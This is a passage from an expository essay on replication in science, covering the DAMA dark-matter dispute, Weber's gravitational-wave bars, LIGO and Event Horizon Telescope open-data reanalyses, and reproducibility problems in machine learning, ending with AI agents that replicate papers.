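DAMA has not made its data public, so even with better crystals, outsiders cannot check its analysis by reproducing the result or reanalysing the flashes with other methods. The ANAIS and COSINE teams have released their processed data. A reanalysis in *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data* (2025) used a different statistical method and again found a modulation compatible with zero.

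### Whether the analysis creates the rhythm

Access to DAMA's data would matter most for testing a proposal that its yearly signal comes from its arithmetic. DAMA's physicists subtract the average rate of each yearly cycle and fit a cosine to what remains. If the background rises slowly and steadily, the rate starts each cycle below that cycle's average and ends above it. Subtracting the next cycle's higher average brings the remainder back down, which produces a sawtooth that repeats every year without a seasonal cause.

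The cosine that best fits a rising sawtooth peaks three-quarters of the way through the cycle. If the cycles start in early September, the peak falls in early June, when the dark matter signal should peak. The cosine's amplitude is the yearly rise divided by π, so to imitate DAMA's signal the background would have to grow each year by about 32 counts per day per tonne per keV, which is nearly 3% of DAMA's estimated background.

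In *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*, Adhikari, Yu and Lee (2022) applied a similar method to COSINE-100's data. They found a significant modulation, but it peaked at almost the opposite time of year from DAMA's. When they simulated DAMA/LIBRA with no dark matter and a background like COSINE-100's, the modulation was about as large as DAMA's but again almost opposite in timing. The sawtooth argument implies this reversal when the background falls, as it should when radioactive impurities decay.

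DAMA's physicists reply that their cycles start in autumn, so the method could produce their signal only if the background kept increasing. Martinez and colleagues agree that such an increase is hard to justify physically. This is a good reply, and the proposal now looks more like a warning about the method than an explanation of DAMA's result. Anyone with a record of the individual flashes and their times could check for the increase directly.

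A detector in the southern hemisphere may help to identify whether some unknown seasonal effect on the equipment is causing DAMA's signal. The SABRE collaboration plans one detector at Gran Sasso and another in a gold mine in Victoria, Australia. Dark matter should produce a peak in June at both sites, whereas a seasonal effect would probably differ between them.

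## Public data from LIGO and the Event Horizon Telescope

DAMA's physicists have kept their data private, so their rivals could test the claim only by running their own crystal detectors. LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, and the Event Horizon Telescope, which makes images of black holes, publish data that anyone can reanalyse. Outsiders have used these data to dispute both projects' most famous results and to find colliding black holes that LIGO's own searches had missed. Decades before LIGO, physicists argued over gravitational waves without public data, and that argument led a sociologist to doubt replication in general.

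### Joseph Weber's bars and the experimenters' regress

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that massive bodies produce ripples in space, called gravitational waves, when they orbit each other or collide. A passing wave stretches and squeezes everything by a tiny fraction of its length, called the strain. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect these waves with suspended aluminium bars, each weighing about a tonne, that would ring at 1,660 cycles a second if a wave struck them. Sensors around the middle of each bar turned the ringing into a voltage. *The Search for Gravitational Waves*, a review of the field, puts the bars' sensitivity at a strain of about 10⁻¹⁶.

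In 1969 Weber announced that two bars about 1,000 kilometres apart, one in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, rang at the same moment about once a day. He thought it almost impossible that all the coincidences were accidental. According to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010), about ten groups tried to repeat his results, some with more sensitive bars, and none succeeded. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, built a detector similar to Weber's. In six months it registered one pulse, which was most likely noise, according to *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017). Theorists also found Weber's result hard to reconcile with general relativity.

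By 1975 most physicists agreed that Weber had not shown that he had detected gravitational waves. The US National Science Foundation cut his funding in 1987, but he kept working with his bar detectors until he died in 2000, still convinced that he had detected many waves, as *The Emergence of Gravitational Wave Science* (2016) recounts.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, interviewed scientists on both sides and described what he called the experimenters' regress. Physicists can tell that a gravitational-wave detector is good if it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists need a good detector to find that out. Weber's critics could therefore call his bars faulty, Weber could call theirs insensitive, and no further experiment would force either side to give way. According to Voleti's summary in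 *Experimenter's Regress* (2021), Collins held that scientists' reasons for doubting Weber either had nothing to do with evidence or were disputed among the critics themselves.

The regress hardly arose for OPERA, because nearly everyone already knew how fast neutrinos should travel. It arises in a mild form for DAMA, because DAMA's defenders can argue that the crystals in ANAIS respond differently to dark matter from DAMA's.

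Allan Franklin, the physicist who later wrote about replication with Laymon, answered Collins in 1994 in *How to Avoid the Experimenter's Regress*. He argued that physicists could judge the experiments on other grounds without knowing the right answer. The critics had tested their detectors with electrical pulses of known energy and analysed their recordings with Weber's preferred method as well as their own. Weber had reported coincidences between recordings from two detectors that were made four hours apart. An article in Nautilus lists this among the objections to his work and describes the critics' results as far more credible.

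Collins replied that a calibration can also be disputed. On a Cardiff University page about his chapter on Weber, he suggests that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by denying that an electrical pulse is a fair substitute for a gravitational wave. Weber and his colleague Sinsky had also calibrated a bar with gravity, by vibrating a second bar nearby whose changing pull shook the first. Collins thinks Weber could have rejected even this test, because the pull of a nearby object is not a wave.

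Collins is right that no calibration could have compelled Weber to give up. But each calibration result he rejected would have made his claim harder to believe, because he would have been defending a detector that did not respond to any signal people could deliberately produce. Later instruments also made the dispute less important. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) notes that laser detectors became far more sensitive than the bars, and physicists using them have not found events as strong as those Weber claimed.

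### Why LIGO has two sites

In LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, laser light travels back and forth along two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. A wave that lengthens one arm relative to the other changes how the two beams combine. On 14 September 2015, LIGO's physicists detected their first wave, GW150914, which came from two merging black holes. Its strain was about 10⁻²¹, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the smallest strain Weber's bars could register. It changed the length of the arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

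Many other things disturb the mirrors by that much, including ground movements and short bursts of noise called glitches, which often have no known cause. LIGO therefore has detectors at Hanford in Washington state and at Livingston in Louisiana, about 3,000 kilometres apart. A gravitational wave moves at the speed of light and reaches both within 10 milliseconds of each other, whereas a local disturbance affects only one. If unrelated glitches occur at rates R_H at Hanford and R_L at Livingston, the rate of accidental coincidences is

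R_H × R_L × 0.02 seconds

where 0.02 seconds is the full width of the window, from 10 milliseconds early to 10 late. Suppose that each detector has one glitch an hour that looks like a wave. One detector alone would give 24 false alarms a day, while the pair would give about one in 20 years.

LIGO's physicists do not rely on this formula, because the noise varies. They shift one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that any remaining coincidence must be accidental, and repeat this millions of times to learn how often noise alone looks like a wave. They used this method in two kinds of search, one for the signal shapes that general relativity predicts and one that assumes very little about the shape, and GW150914 was highly significant in both. But the method assumes that the noise at the two sites is unrelated. If a common cause disturbed both detectors with a fixed delay,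 shifting the data would break up that pattern, and the physicists would underestimate how often noise can look like a wave.

The two LIGO detectors share a design, so a design fault could affect both. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), LIGO's latest catalogue of events, describes two detectors that other groups built. Virgo, in Italy, has arms 3 kilometres long, and KAGRA, in a Japanese mine, uses cooled mirrors to reduce noise. Both are less sensitive than LIGO, which can detect a pair of merging neutron stars at about 160 megaparsecs (520 million light-years), compared with 54 for Virgo and 1.3 for KAGRA when it ran in 2023. Virgo can still record the loudest events. On 11 October 2024 physicists detected a strong signal with Virgo and LIGO's Hanford detector, two machines of different design. A third LIGO detector, under construction in India, will help astronomers locate sources in the sky, but it will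 use the same design and hardware as the other two, so it would probably share any design fault.

LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA also share their data and analyse them jointly, so they have no rival collaboration to check their analysis, whereas ATLAS and CMS compete with each other. Outside researchers have done some of this checking.

### What LIGO's open data centre releases

The Gravitational Wave Open Science Center publishes data from the whole detector network. Its main product is the calibrated strain, the relative change in a detector's arm length, sampled 16,384 times a second and stored in files that each cover 4,096 seconds. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the Second Part* (2026) describes the latest release, which covers April 2024 to January 2025. The release also includes a smaller version of the strain data with a quarter as many samples, a record of times when the data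 are unreliable, and hourly estimates of LIGO's calibration error. The files have gaps where a detector was off or its data were unusable.

The collaboration keeps new data private at first. Data from the observing run that ended in January 2024 became public about 19 months later, with *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the First Part* (2025), and data from the run that ended in January 2025 followed after about 16 months. CERN's experiments wait about five years to release theirs. Short stretches of data around a discovery can come out earlier. For GW150914, LIGO released 4,096 seconds of strain and the numbers behind the main figure of its announcement.

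The centre also lists the times when LIGO's physicists moved the mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. In the latest run they imitated the faint, steady waves of 18 imaginary spinning neutron stars almost continuously, so analysts can check whether their methods recover the signals. This is a modern form of the calibration that Collins and Franklin argued about. It has the same logical limit, because a pushed mirror is not a gravitational wave, but it tests everything that happens after a mirror moves.

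### The Copenhagen group's correlated noise

In June 2017 five physicists in Copenhagen questioned the assumption that LIGO's two detectors have unrelated noise. Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017), in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*, accepted that GW150914 stood out from the noise by more than five sigma. They doubted that the 6.9-millisecond delay between the two sites was specific to the event. To measure similar delays in the noise, they calculated

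C(t, τ, w) = correlation of H from t + τ to t + τ + w with L from t to t + w

Here H and L are the Hanford and Livingston data, w is the length of the stretches being compared, and τ is the lag between them. C is 1 if the two stretches rise and fall together, −1 if one is an upside-down copy of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Because of how the detectors are oriented, a wave appears roughly upside down at one site relative to the other, so a real signal gives a strongly negative C.

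The Copenhagen physicists reported two suspicious patterns. The first was in the calibration lines, the steady vibrations that LIGO's staff add at known frequencies. Within the 0.2 seconds around the event, the lines near 35 cycles a second at the two sites matched best at a lag of about 7 milliseconds. The second was that, after they subtracted the theoretical signal from the data, what remained at the two sites correlated most strongly at the same lag. They found similar behaviour for two later events. They wrote that such correlations challenged "the integrity of the claim of gravitational wave detection", but they did not claim that noise had produced GW150914.

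The lag in the calibration lines is weak evidence. Livingston's two lines average 35.0 cycles a second and Hanford's average 36.3, so the patterns drift past each other about 1.3 times a second. A match at any particular lag should recur about that often, so finding one near 7 milliseconds in a chosen window isn't very surprising.

In *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018) tested the second, more worrying pattern with the Copenhagen group's own statistic. They traced the correlation to the waveform that LIGO's physicists had subtracted for the figure in their announcement, after adjusting it by eye to illustrate the signal. If the subtracted waveform fits poorly, some of the real wave remains in both detectors' data, with the same delay between them. Nielsen and colleagues instead subtracted the best-fitting waveform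 and compared the result with about 100,000 samples of simulated noise.

| Waveform subtracted | Strongest anti-correlation near 7 ms | Probability from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO's illustrative waveform | 0.80 | about 0.001 |
| Best-fitting waveform | 0.37 | about 0.4 |

They also tripled the length of the window, moved its start and narrowed the frequency range. The remaining correlation changed with each choice, as expected of noise, but never became significant.

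LIGO's and Virgo's physicists replied in August 2019 with *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals*. They confirmed that the published figure contains an anti-correlation of about three sigma and took it as evidence that the subtraction was imperfect. With a better waveform, they found no significant correlation at any lag. The Copenhagen group had found a real flaw in the figure, but it did not affect the detection because LIGO's physicists had not used the leftover noise to calculate its significance.

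Seventeen months after the claim appeared, Nielsen and colleagues published the first thorough test of it with public data. They used PyCBC, software that LIGO's own searches also use, so their test was not entirely independent of LIGO's methods, though it was simple enough for others to repeat with different tools. The best evidence that LIGO's signals are real came in August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo recorded two merging neutron stars and other telescopes observed gamma rays and light from the same collision. Correlated noise in the detectors could not have caused the gamma rays or the light.

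### Black-hole mergers that outsiders found

Other groups searched the public strain data for signals that the collaboration had missed. These searches produce long lists of candidates, and analysts estimate the probability that each one is a real event and not noise. LIGO's catalogues and the outside catalogues generally include candidates with a probability above 0.5, so some events in every catalogue are probably noise.

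The first outside catalogue, *1-OGC* (2018), covered LIGO's first observing run. It lists about 150,000 candidates but reports only three as individually significant. A group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton then wrote a search program from scratch, with its own methods for rejecting glitches and combining data from the detectors. In *A New Search Pipeline for Compact Binary Mergers* (2019), Venumadhav, Zackay and colleagues reported a new merger, GW151216, in the first-run data. Later that year, the group reported further mergers from the second run in *New binary black hole mergers in the second observing run*.

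A different outside group checked some of these claims. Nitz, Dent and colleagues (2019), in *2-OGC*, searched the data from both runs and confirmed three of the mergers from the second run. GW151216 was not among the events they confirmed, and they added a marginal event of their own. The Princeton group and its colleagues went on to search the third run:

- In the first half, they found ten new mergers, as they reported in *New binary black hole mergers in the LIGO-Virgo O3a data* (2022). They also recovered all but six of the black-hole mergers that LIGO had listed from times when both of its detectors were running. Three of the six were loud events that their own quality test had wrongly rejected.
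- In the second half, they found six new candidates but confirmed only 17 of the 30 comparable mergers in LIGO's catalogue, according to *New binary black hole mergers in the LIGO-Virgo O3b data* (2023).
- When they added finer details of the predicted signals to the search, they found 11 more candidates across the whole run, as *New black hole mergers in the LIGO-Virgo O3 data* (2023) reports. The probabilities ranged from 0.52 to 0.88, so if they are right, between one and five of the 11 are probably noise.

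These results show how much a catalogue depends on the search method when signals are weak. A group that confirms 17 of 30 mergers has not refuted the other 13, since its program may be less sensitive to them, or may reject them for the same reason it rejected the three loud events. Because both groups search the same recordings, their agreement mainly shows that a candidate does not depend on the choices in one program.

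LIGO's catalogues contain only events that the collaboration's own searches identified. This keeps the catalogues consistent but leaves readers to compare them with outside lists themselves. In August 2021 the collaboration reanalysed the first half of the third run in *GWTC-2.1* (2021) and raised its count from 39 events to 44. It added eight, so three earlier events must have fallen below the threshold. Another outside catalogue had already reported four of the eight. The latest catalogue paper, also titled *GWTC-5.0* (2026), lists 390 events. In its conclusion, the collaboration says that past releases of public data led to additional candidates, and it cites 13 outside papers.

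### Many images from the same telescope data

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is an array of radio telescopes on several continents. In April 2019 its collaboration published an image of M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, based on observations from 2017. The image shows a bright ring around a dark centre. The ring is about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly the apparent size of an orange on the Moon.

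No telescope in the array can take such a picture by itself. Each pair of telescopes measures how much the brightness of the sky varies at one scale and in one direction. The scale is

θ = λ / B

where λ is the wavelength, 1.3 millimetres, and B is the distance between the telescopes as seen from the black hole. For B = 10,700 kilometres, θ is about 25 microarcseconds, which is close to the finest detail the array can resolve. As the Earth turns, the distance and direction change, so each pair contributes a series of measurements.

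If astronomers had measurements for every distance and direction between telescopes, they could calculate a single correct image. In 2017 the telescopes that could see M87 stood at only five places, which makes ten widely separated pairs, so many different images fit the data equally well. The atmosphere also delays the signal at each telescope by an unknown amount. Astronomers can cancel these delays by adding up the measurements around a triangle of telescopes, but five places give only six independent triangles, fewer than the ten pairs. To settle on one image, they have to make assumptions, for example that brightness is never negative or that all the light comes from a small patch of sky.

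The collaboration's members worried that they might find a ring because they expected one. In 2018 they split into four teams, which made images of M87* without discussing their work with one another. All four teams got a ring that was brighter on its southern side. The collaboration then ran three imaging programs with thousands of combinations of settings on artificial data, some of it made from discs and pairs of spots instead of rings, and kept the settings that could recover the correct shapes. This test resembles the one at CDF with events that contained no bottom quarks, because the methods had to avoid finding a ring when there was none. But the teams all used the same observations, so the exercise could guard only against errors in making the image.

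### A different picture of M87*

The collaboration released the data from these observations, and in 2022 three astronomers in Japan used them to produce a very different image. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, found no ring, but a bright core made up of three features and a jet extending from it, like the one astronomers see at longer wavelengths.

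Miyoshi and colleagues argue that a gap in the data, together with the assumption that the light comes from a very small area, produced the ring. They say the array has no measurements at a scale of about 40 microarcseconds, which by the formula above would need telescopes about 6,700 kilometres apart, and that the ring is about the same size. As evidence, they made ring-like images from simulated observations of a single point of light.

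The collaboration answered in June 2022 on a web page titled *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*. It pointed out that four other analyses had reconstructed the ring with various methods, besides the three imaging and two modelling techniques in its own papers. It also stated that the data could not constrain a large jet. Miyoshi and colleagues argued in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) that three of those four analyses could not count as independent.

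All of these analyses could share an error caused by the gap, so counting them cannot settle the matter. A better test is to observe M87* with different gaps. In 2018 the collaboration observed it again with an additional telescope in Greenland and found a ring of nearly the same size, although its brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. Observations in 2021, with more telescopes, again showed a ring of the same size. If gaps in the 2017 data had created the ring, it should have changed size or disappeared when the array changed. But most of the telescopes were the same in all three years, so some of the gaps were too.

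The jet image has less independent support. In a follow-up under the same title, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), Miyoshi's group acknowledges that nobody had previously observed the core structure the group reported, and that the case for it had rested entirely on a better fit to the data. A better fit is weak evidence when so many images are possible, because an image covering a wider area has more freedom to match the data. By then, other astronomers had imaged M87* at a longer wavelength with a largely different array. Like the EHT, they interpreted the core as a ring, though about 50% wider, and they saw a jet connected to it. A larger ring is plausible because the gas around a black hole is less transparent at longer wavelengths, but Miyoshi's group disputes the ring interpretation in the follow-up.

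The ring is probably real, given the later observations and the tests on artificial data. Miyoshi's group has made a similar argument about the EHT's image of Sgr A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A\** (2024) reports a shape elongated from east to west and suggests that gaps in the array can produce a ring about 50 microarcseconds wide even from a point of light or from noise.

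### Faults that public data may not reveal

Everyone who has argued about the image of M87* started from the same recordings. Each telescope stores its signal with time stamps from an atomic clock. Specialists then combine and calibrate the recordings, and outsiders make images from the much smaller data set that results. Outsiders can question the assumptions behind the image, but they would struggle to find a faulty receiver or clock at one telescope. Similarly, nobody could have found OPERA's loose connector by reanalysing its list of neutrino arrival times.

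Outsiders know far less about LIGO's detectors than the people who run them. The strain data amounts to about 4 terabytes a year for each detector, while the full recordings take up several petabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. Most of the rest comes from hundreds of thousands of channels that monitor the equipment and its surroundings, including laser power, temperature, ground motion and mirror alignment. The Gravitational Wave Open Science Center has released a subset of these channels since the third observing run. LIGO's physicists use such channels to decide whether a candidate signal was a glitch, so an outsider who finds a weak signal in the strain has less evidence for judging it.

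Insiders caught three faults in LIGO's data from autumn 2024. The software that removes the hum of the power supply was not working properly at either site. At Hanford, the calibration did not fully account for a change to the optical equipment, and on 25 September the detector was miscalibrated for about two hours. The collaboration corrected the strain data for the whole period from early September to mid-November before releasing them, and described the faults in *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the Second Part*. An outsider with only the original strain data would have had little chance of discovering the change to the optics.

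The two-hour fault was an exception because a strong gravitational wave happened to arrive during it. Physicists could check Hanford's calibration by comparing its signal with the shape that general relativity predicts and with the signals at the other detectors. An outsider could in principle do the same with the public strain data, but only if a loud enough wave arrived during a fault, and only by assuming that general relativity is correct.

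## Machine learning's reproducibility problem when reruns were cheap

Outsiders who doubt a LIGO signal can reanalyse the recordings, but they cannot run the detectors. Machine learning researchers rarely faced that obstacle before very large models. In machine learning, a program called a model adjusts itself to fit examples, a process called training, and then makes predictions about new cases. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that results should be much easier to reproduce than in biology or physics because the only apparatus is a computer. Yet researchers often failed to obtain one another's results, even when they needed only an ordinary desktop computer to try.

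Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2023 and concerns small experiments. Training the largest models has since become far more expensive, while AI systems that write software have made the programming much cheaper.

### An algorithm that seems to beat itself

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Chance affects the program's starting values and the actions it tries in every run. A number called the random seed determines these chance elements.

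In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. The task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal earns reward by running. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016. A researcher who labelled the better group "new method" could have claimed a clear improvement over TRPO, although both groups were TRPO.

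The example doesn't show how often this happens. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and many of the other divisions would probably look less dramatic. But researchers had this kind of freedom. Some averaged fewer than five runs, and others reported only the best few of a larger number. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did Henderson and colleagues' own paper.

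A rule of thumb shows how far short five runs can fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two algorithms at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about

n = 16 (s/d)²

runs of each, where *s* is the typical spread between single runs. For another algorithm, DDPG, Henderson and colleagues report an average HalfCheetah score of 4,198 with a standard error of 606 over five runs. The spread is therefore about 606 × √5, or 1,355. A 25% improvement would be about 1,050 points, and detecting it would take about 27 runs of each algorithm.

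A second problem is that "the same algorithm" can mean different programs, and more seeds would not have solved it. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings, five runs each, on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Implementation of TRPO | HalfCheetah score | Hopper score |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
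| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The TRPO implementation with the best Hopper score had the worst HalfCheetah score. A researcher could easily have shown that a new method outperformed TRPO on HalfCheetah by comparing it with that implementation, perhaps without knowing that better ones existed. The differences came from details that researchers often left out of their papers.

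Henderson and colleagues could find this out by training hundreds of small models. The same question is much harder to answer for the largest language models, because their developers can't afford to train each one repeatedly with different seeds.

### 255 papers implemented from scratch

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), Edward Raff, a computer scientist at Booz Allen Hamilton, studied whether a reader could reproduce a result from the published paper alone. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement methods from 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the original code. He counted an attempt as successful if his own program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, and he allowed some leeway, accepting a 300-fold speed-up, for example, where the paper had claimed 700-fold. He succeeded with 162 papers, or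 63.5%.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success. Papers did better if their authors:

- wrote clearly enough that he needed few readings before he could implement the method;
- stated the hyperparameters, which are the settings a researcher chooses before training;
- used more tables and fewer equations per page;
- focused on experiments more than on theory.

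Raff found that the year of publication made no detectable difference to whether he could reproduce a paper, so he saw no sign that the problem was new or getting worse. Whether the authors had released their code didn't matter either. He deliberately avoided reading the code, so this result suggests that authors who shared it did not describe their methods any better.

Help from the authors was the best single predictor of whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He wrote to the authors about 50 papers, and succeeded with 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply but only 1 of the 24 for which he did not. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer, so the replies may not have caused all of the difference. Raff succeeded with 139 of the 205 papers (68%) whose authors he did not contact. He often wrote to authors because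 something was missing or unclear, so many of the 50 papers plausibly did not contain enough information to implement the method.

Raff never managed to implement a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. He suggests that authors may leave out details of how their cluster was organised, but he could not test this. As counterexamples, Pineau and colleagues cite the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Google's early language model BERT, which other groups reproduced within months of their release. Many people wanted working copies of those systems, and that demand may matter more than the cost.

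Raff made all the attempts himself, on topics that interested him, and some of the methods were already well known. Another programmer might have failed on different papers. His measure of readability is also partly circular, because a reader goes back to a paper more often when the implementation is going badly. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. Working from memory, he blamed failures mostly on ambiguous notation, missing steps and missing settings. One successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, so a paper he counted as a failure may just be one he had not yet worked out.

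### Test data that leaks into training

A result can also reproduce perfectly and be wrong, as Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet was. Researchers measure a model's accuracy on a test set of cases kept apart from the training data. If information about the test cases reaches the model during training, which is called data leakage, the score will be too high. Suppose a quarter of the test cases are copies of training cases, and a model gets all of those right but only 60% of the new ones. Its measured accuracy will be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%, and anyone who reruns the code will get 70% again.

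Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reviews in which scientists had found leakage in their own fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They sort the errors into three broad groups:

- The researchers did not separate the training and test data properly. They may have had no test set, left duplicates in both sets, or prepared the two sets together.
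- The model used information that it should not have had. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases did not represent the cases that the claim was about. A model that predicts the future, for example, should not train on data from later than its test cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined the prediction of civil wars in detail. Several political scientists had reported that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature, found 124 papers, and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used a test set and shared complete code and data. They found errors in four, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One of these papers filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so the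 filled-in values carried information from one set to the other.

When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and almost disappeared in the fourth. The performance measure in the fourth paper was the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a case where war broke out than to one where it did not, and the complex model's lead on this measure fell from 0.14 to 0.01. All four papers had appeared in leading journals. In an earlier version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) state that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

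Counts of papers with leakage depend on judgement. The 2022 version of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* gives 329 papers, and the published version gives 294. The 2022 version includes all 62 papers from a review of radiology research, but the project's running list at Princeton University includes only 16 of them. By May 2024 that list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These figures don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked for errors and found them. They may well be too low for those fields, since most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

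Finding leakage can take years. A cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 was cited more than 600 times before other researchers found leakage in it in 2023, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. Leakage also affects language models, because their training text may contain the questions researchers later use to test them.

### Code, checklists and badges

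In 2019 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), a leading venue for machine learning research, introduced three reforms. They asked for code with every accepted paper but did not require it. They added a checklist covering details such as how authors had split training and test data and what range of hyperparameters they had tried. They also ran a reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers tried to reproduce the results in the conference's papers.

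More authors linked to their code than before. Pineau and colleagues report that about 40% of authors claimed to have provided code at first submission, though reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers indicated in 5,298 survey answers that code was available, but in only 2,255 that they had looked at it and in 1,315 that it had helped. They gave higher scores to papers with code, which gave authors a reason to share it. None of these figures measures whether published results became more reliable.

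Later evidence suggests that sharing improved more than checking did. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that applied language models to programming tasks. They checked each repository for missing scripts, undocumented data, unspecified software versions and similar faults, and found modest improvement in recent years but persistent gaps. Some conferences award badges to papers whose authors submit code and data for evaluation. Siddiq and colleagues found that a badge often meant the files existed but did not reliably mean they would run.

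Their study assesses whether an outsider would have what is needed to rerun an experiment, not whether the results are right. Language models add difficulties that Henderson and Raff did not face. Researchers may leave out the exact prompts, and many experiments depend on closed models that the developer can change or withdraw.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a more specific remedy, a "model info sheet" of 21 questions on which researchers must argue that their results contain no leakage. They tested it on the four civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error. But they had designed the sheet to catch those kinds of error, so this was an easy test. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

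### Google Health's breast-cancer model

In January 2020 researchers at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their model had produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than radiologists when reading mammograms from Britain and the United States. They did not release the training code or the trained model, and the American scans were not public. In October *Nature* published an objection by Benjamin Haibe-Kains, of the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, and many colleagues, who argued that without the code and a fuller description of the methods, other scientists could not check the work or build on it.

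The Google Health team replied that much of the code depended on the company's internal systems and that many of its components were already public. It added details of its methods, but argued that releasing medical software without regulatory oversight could put patients at risk. Hospitals also had legitimate reasons to protect patients' scans.

Similar objections had come up at NeurIPS. Pineau and colleagues suggest that researchers with confidential data could also report results on a public data set, and they found that many authors in industry managed to supply code by the final deadline. The case for keeping the scans private is stronger than the case for withholding everything else. If the team had released the trained model, hospitals could have tested it on their own mammograms, which would have been a replication with new data that didn't require sharing patient records. With the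 training code, outsiders could have looked for the kind of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan found. Nobody showed that the Google Health result was wrong, but few people outside the team could have checked it.

### Why researchers seldom repeated cheap experiments

The Google Health dispute was unusual, because in many cases other researchers needed only time to attempt a replication. They had little reason to try. Pineau and colleagues describe a bias towards publishing positive results, and write that researchers need much less evidence to publish a new finding than to overturn an old one. Researchers who fail to reproduce a result may have to rule out every mistake of their own before others take the failure seriously. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study which found that papers that fail to replicate are cited more than papers that replicate, so a doubtful result did not necessarily hurt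 its authors.

Most participants in the first reproducibility challenge, which covered papers submitted to another conference in 2018, were students completing a final project for a graduate course. Researchers with careers to build could usually gain more from developing a new method than from reproducing an existing one.

Peer review could not make up for this. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, and one group rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. The experiment tested how consistently reviewers judged papers and involved no reruns. Reviewers who wanted to check the results would often have lacked the time.

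Undocumented choices also added labor to each repeat, beyond the cost of computing. Raff spent most of his years of work finding out what the authors had done, and little of that would have been necessary if they had written everything down. Physicists at rival colliders have strong reasons to repeat each other's work, since the second group to see a new particle shares the credit. The GSI and RIKEN groups looked for element 118 because they wanted to make it themselves. In machine learning, the closest equivalent was a system such as BERT, which others rebuilt because they had a use for it.

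### AI agents as replicators

AI agents, language models that can write and run programs over many steps, could make replication cheap enough that credit for it matters less. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) studied agents that work only from the published materials. They found that agents simply told to replicate a paper do not reliably track their progress or check whether their evidence supports the paper's claims, so they built a workflow, Paper-replication, that organises the work around individual claims.

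In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent specifically for this work. They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers from 1990 to 2026 by deleting one results figure for each task. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor to recreate the missing figure, using a smaller version of the experiment if necessary. Their agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and uses OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 as a programming tool. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks of the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

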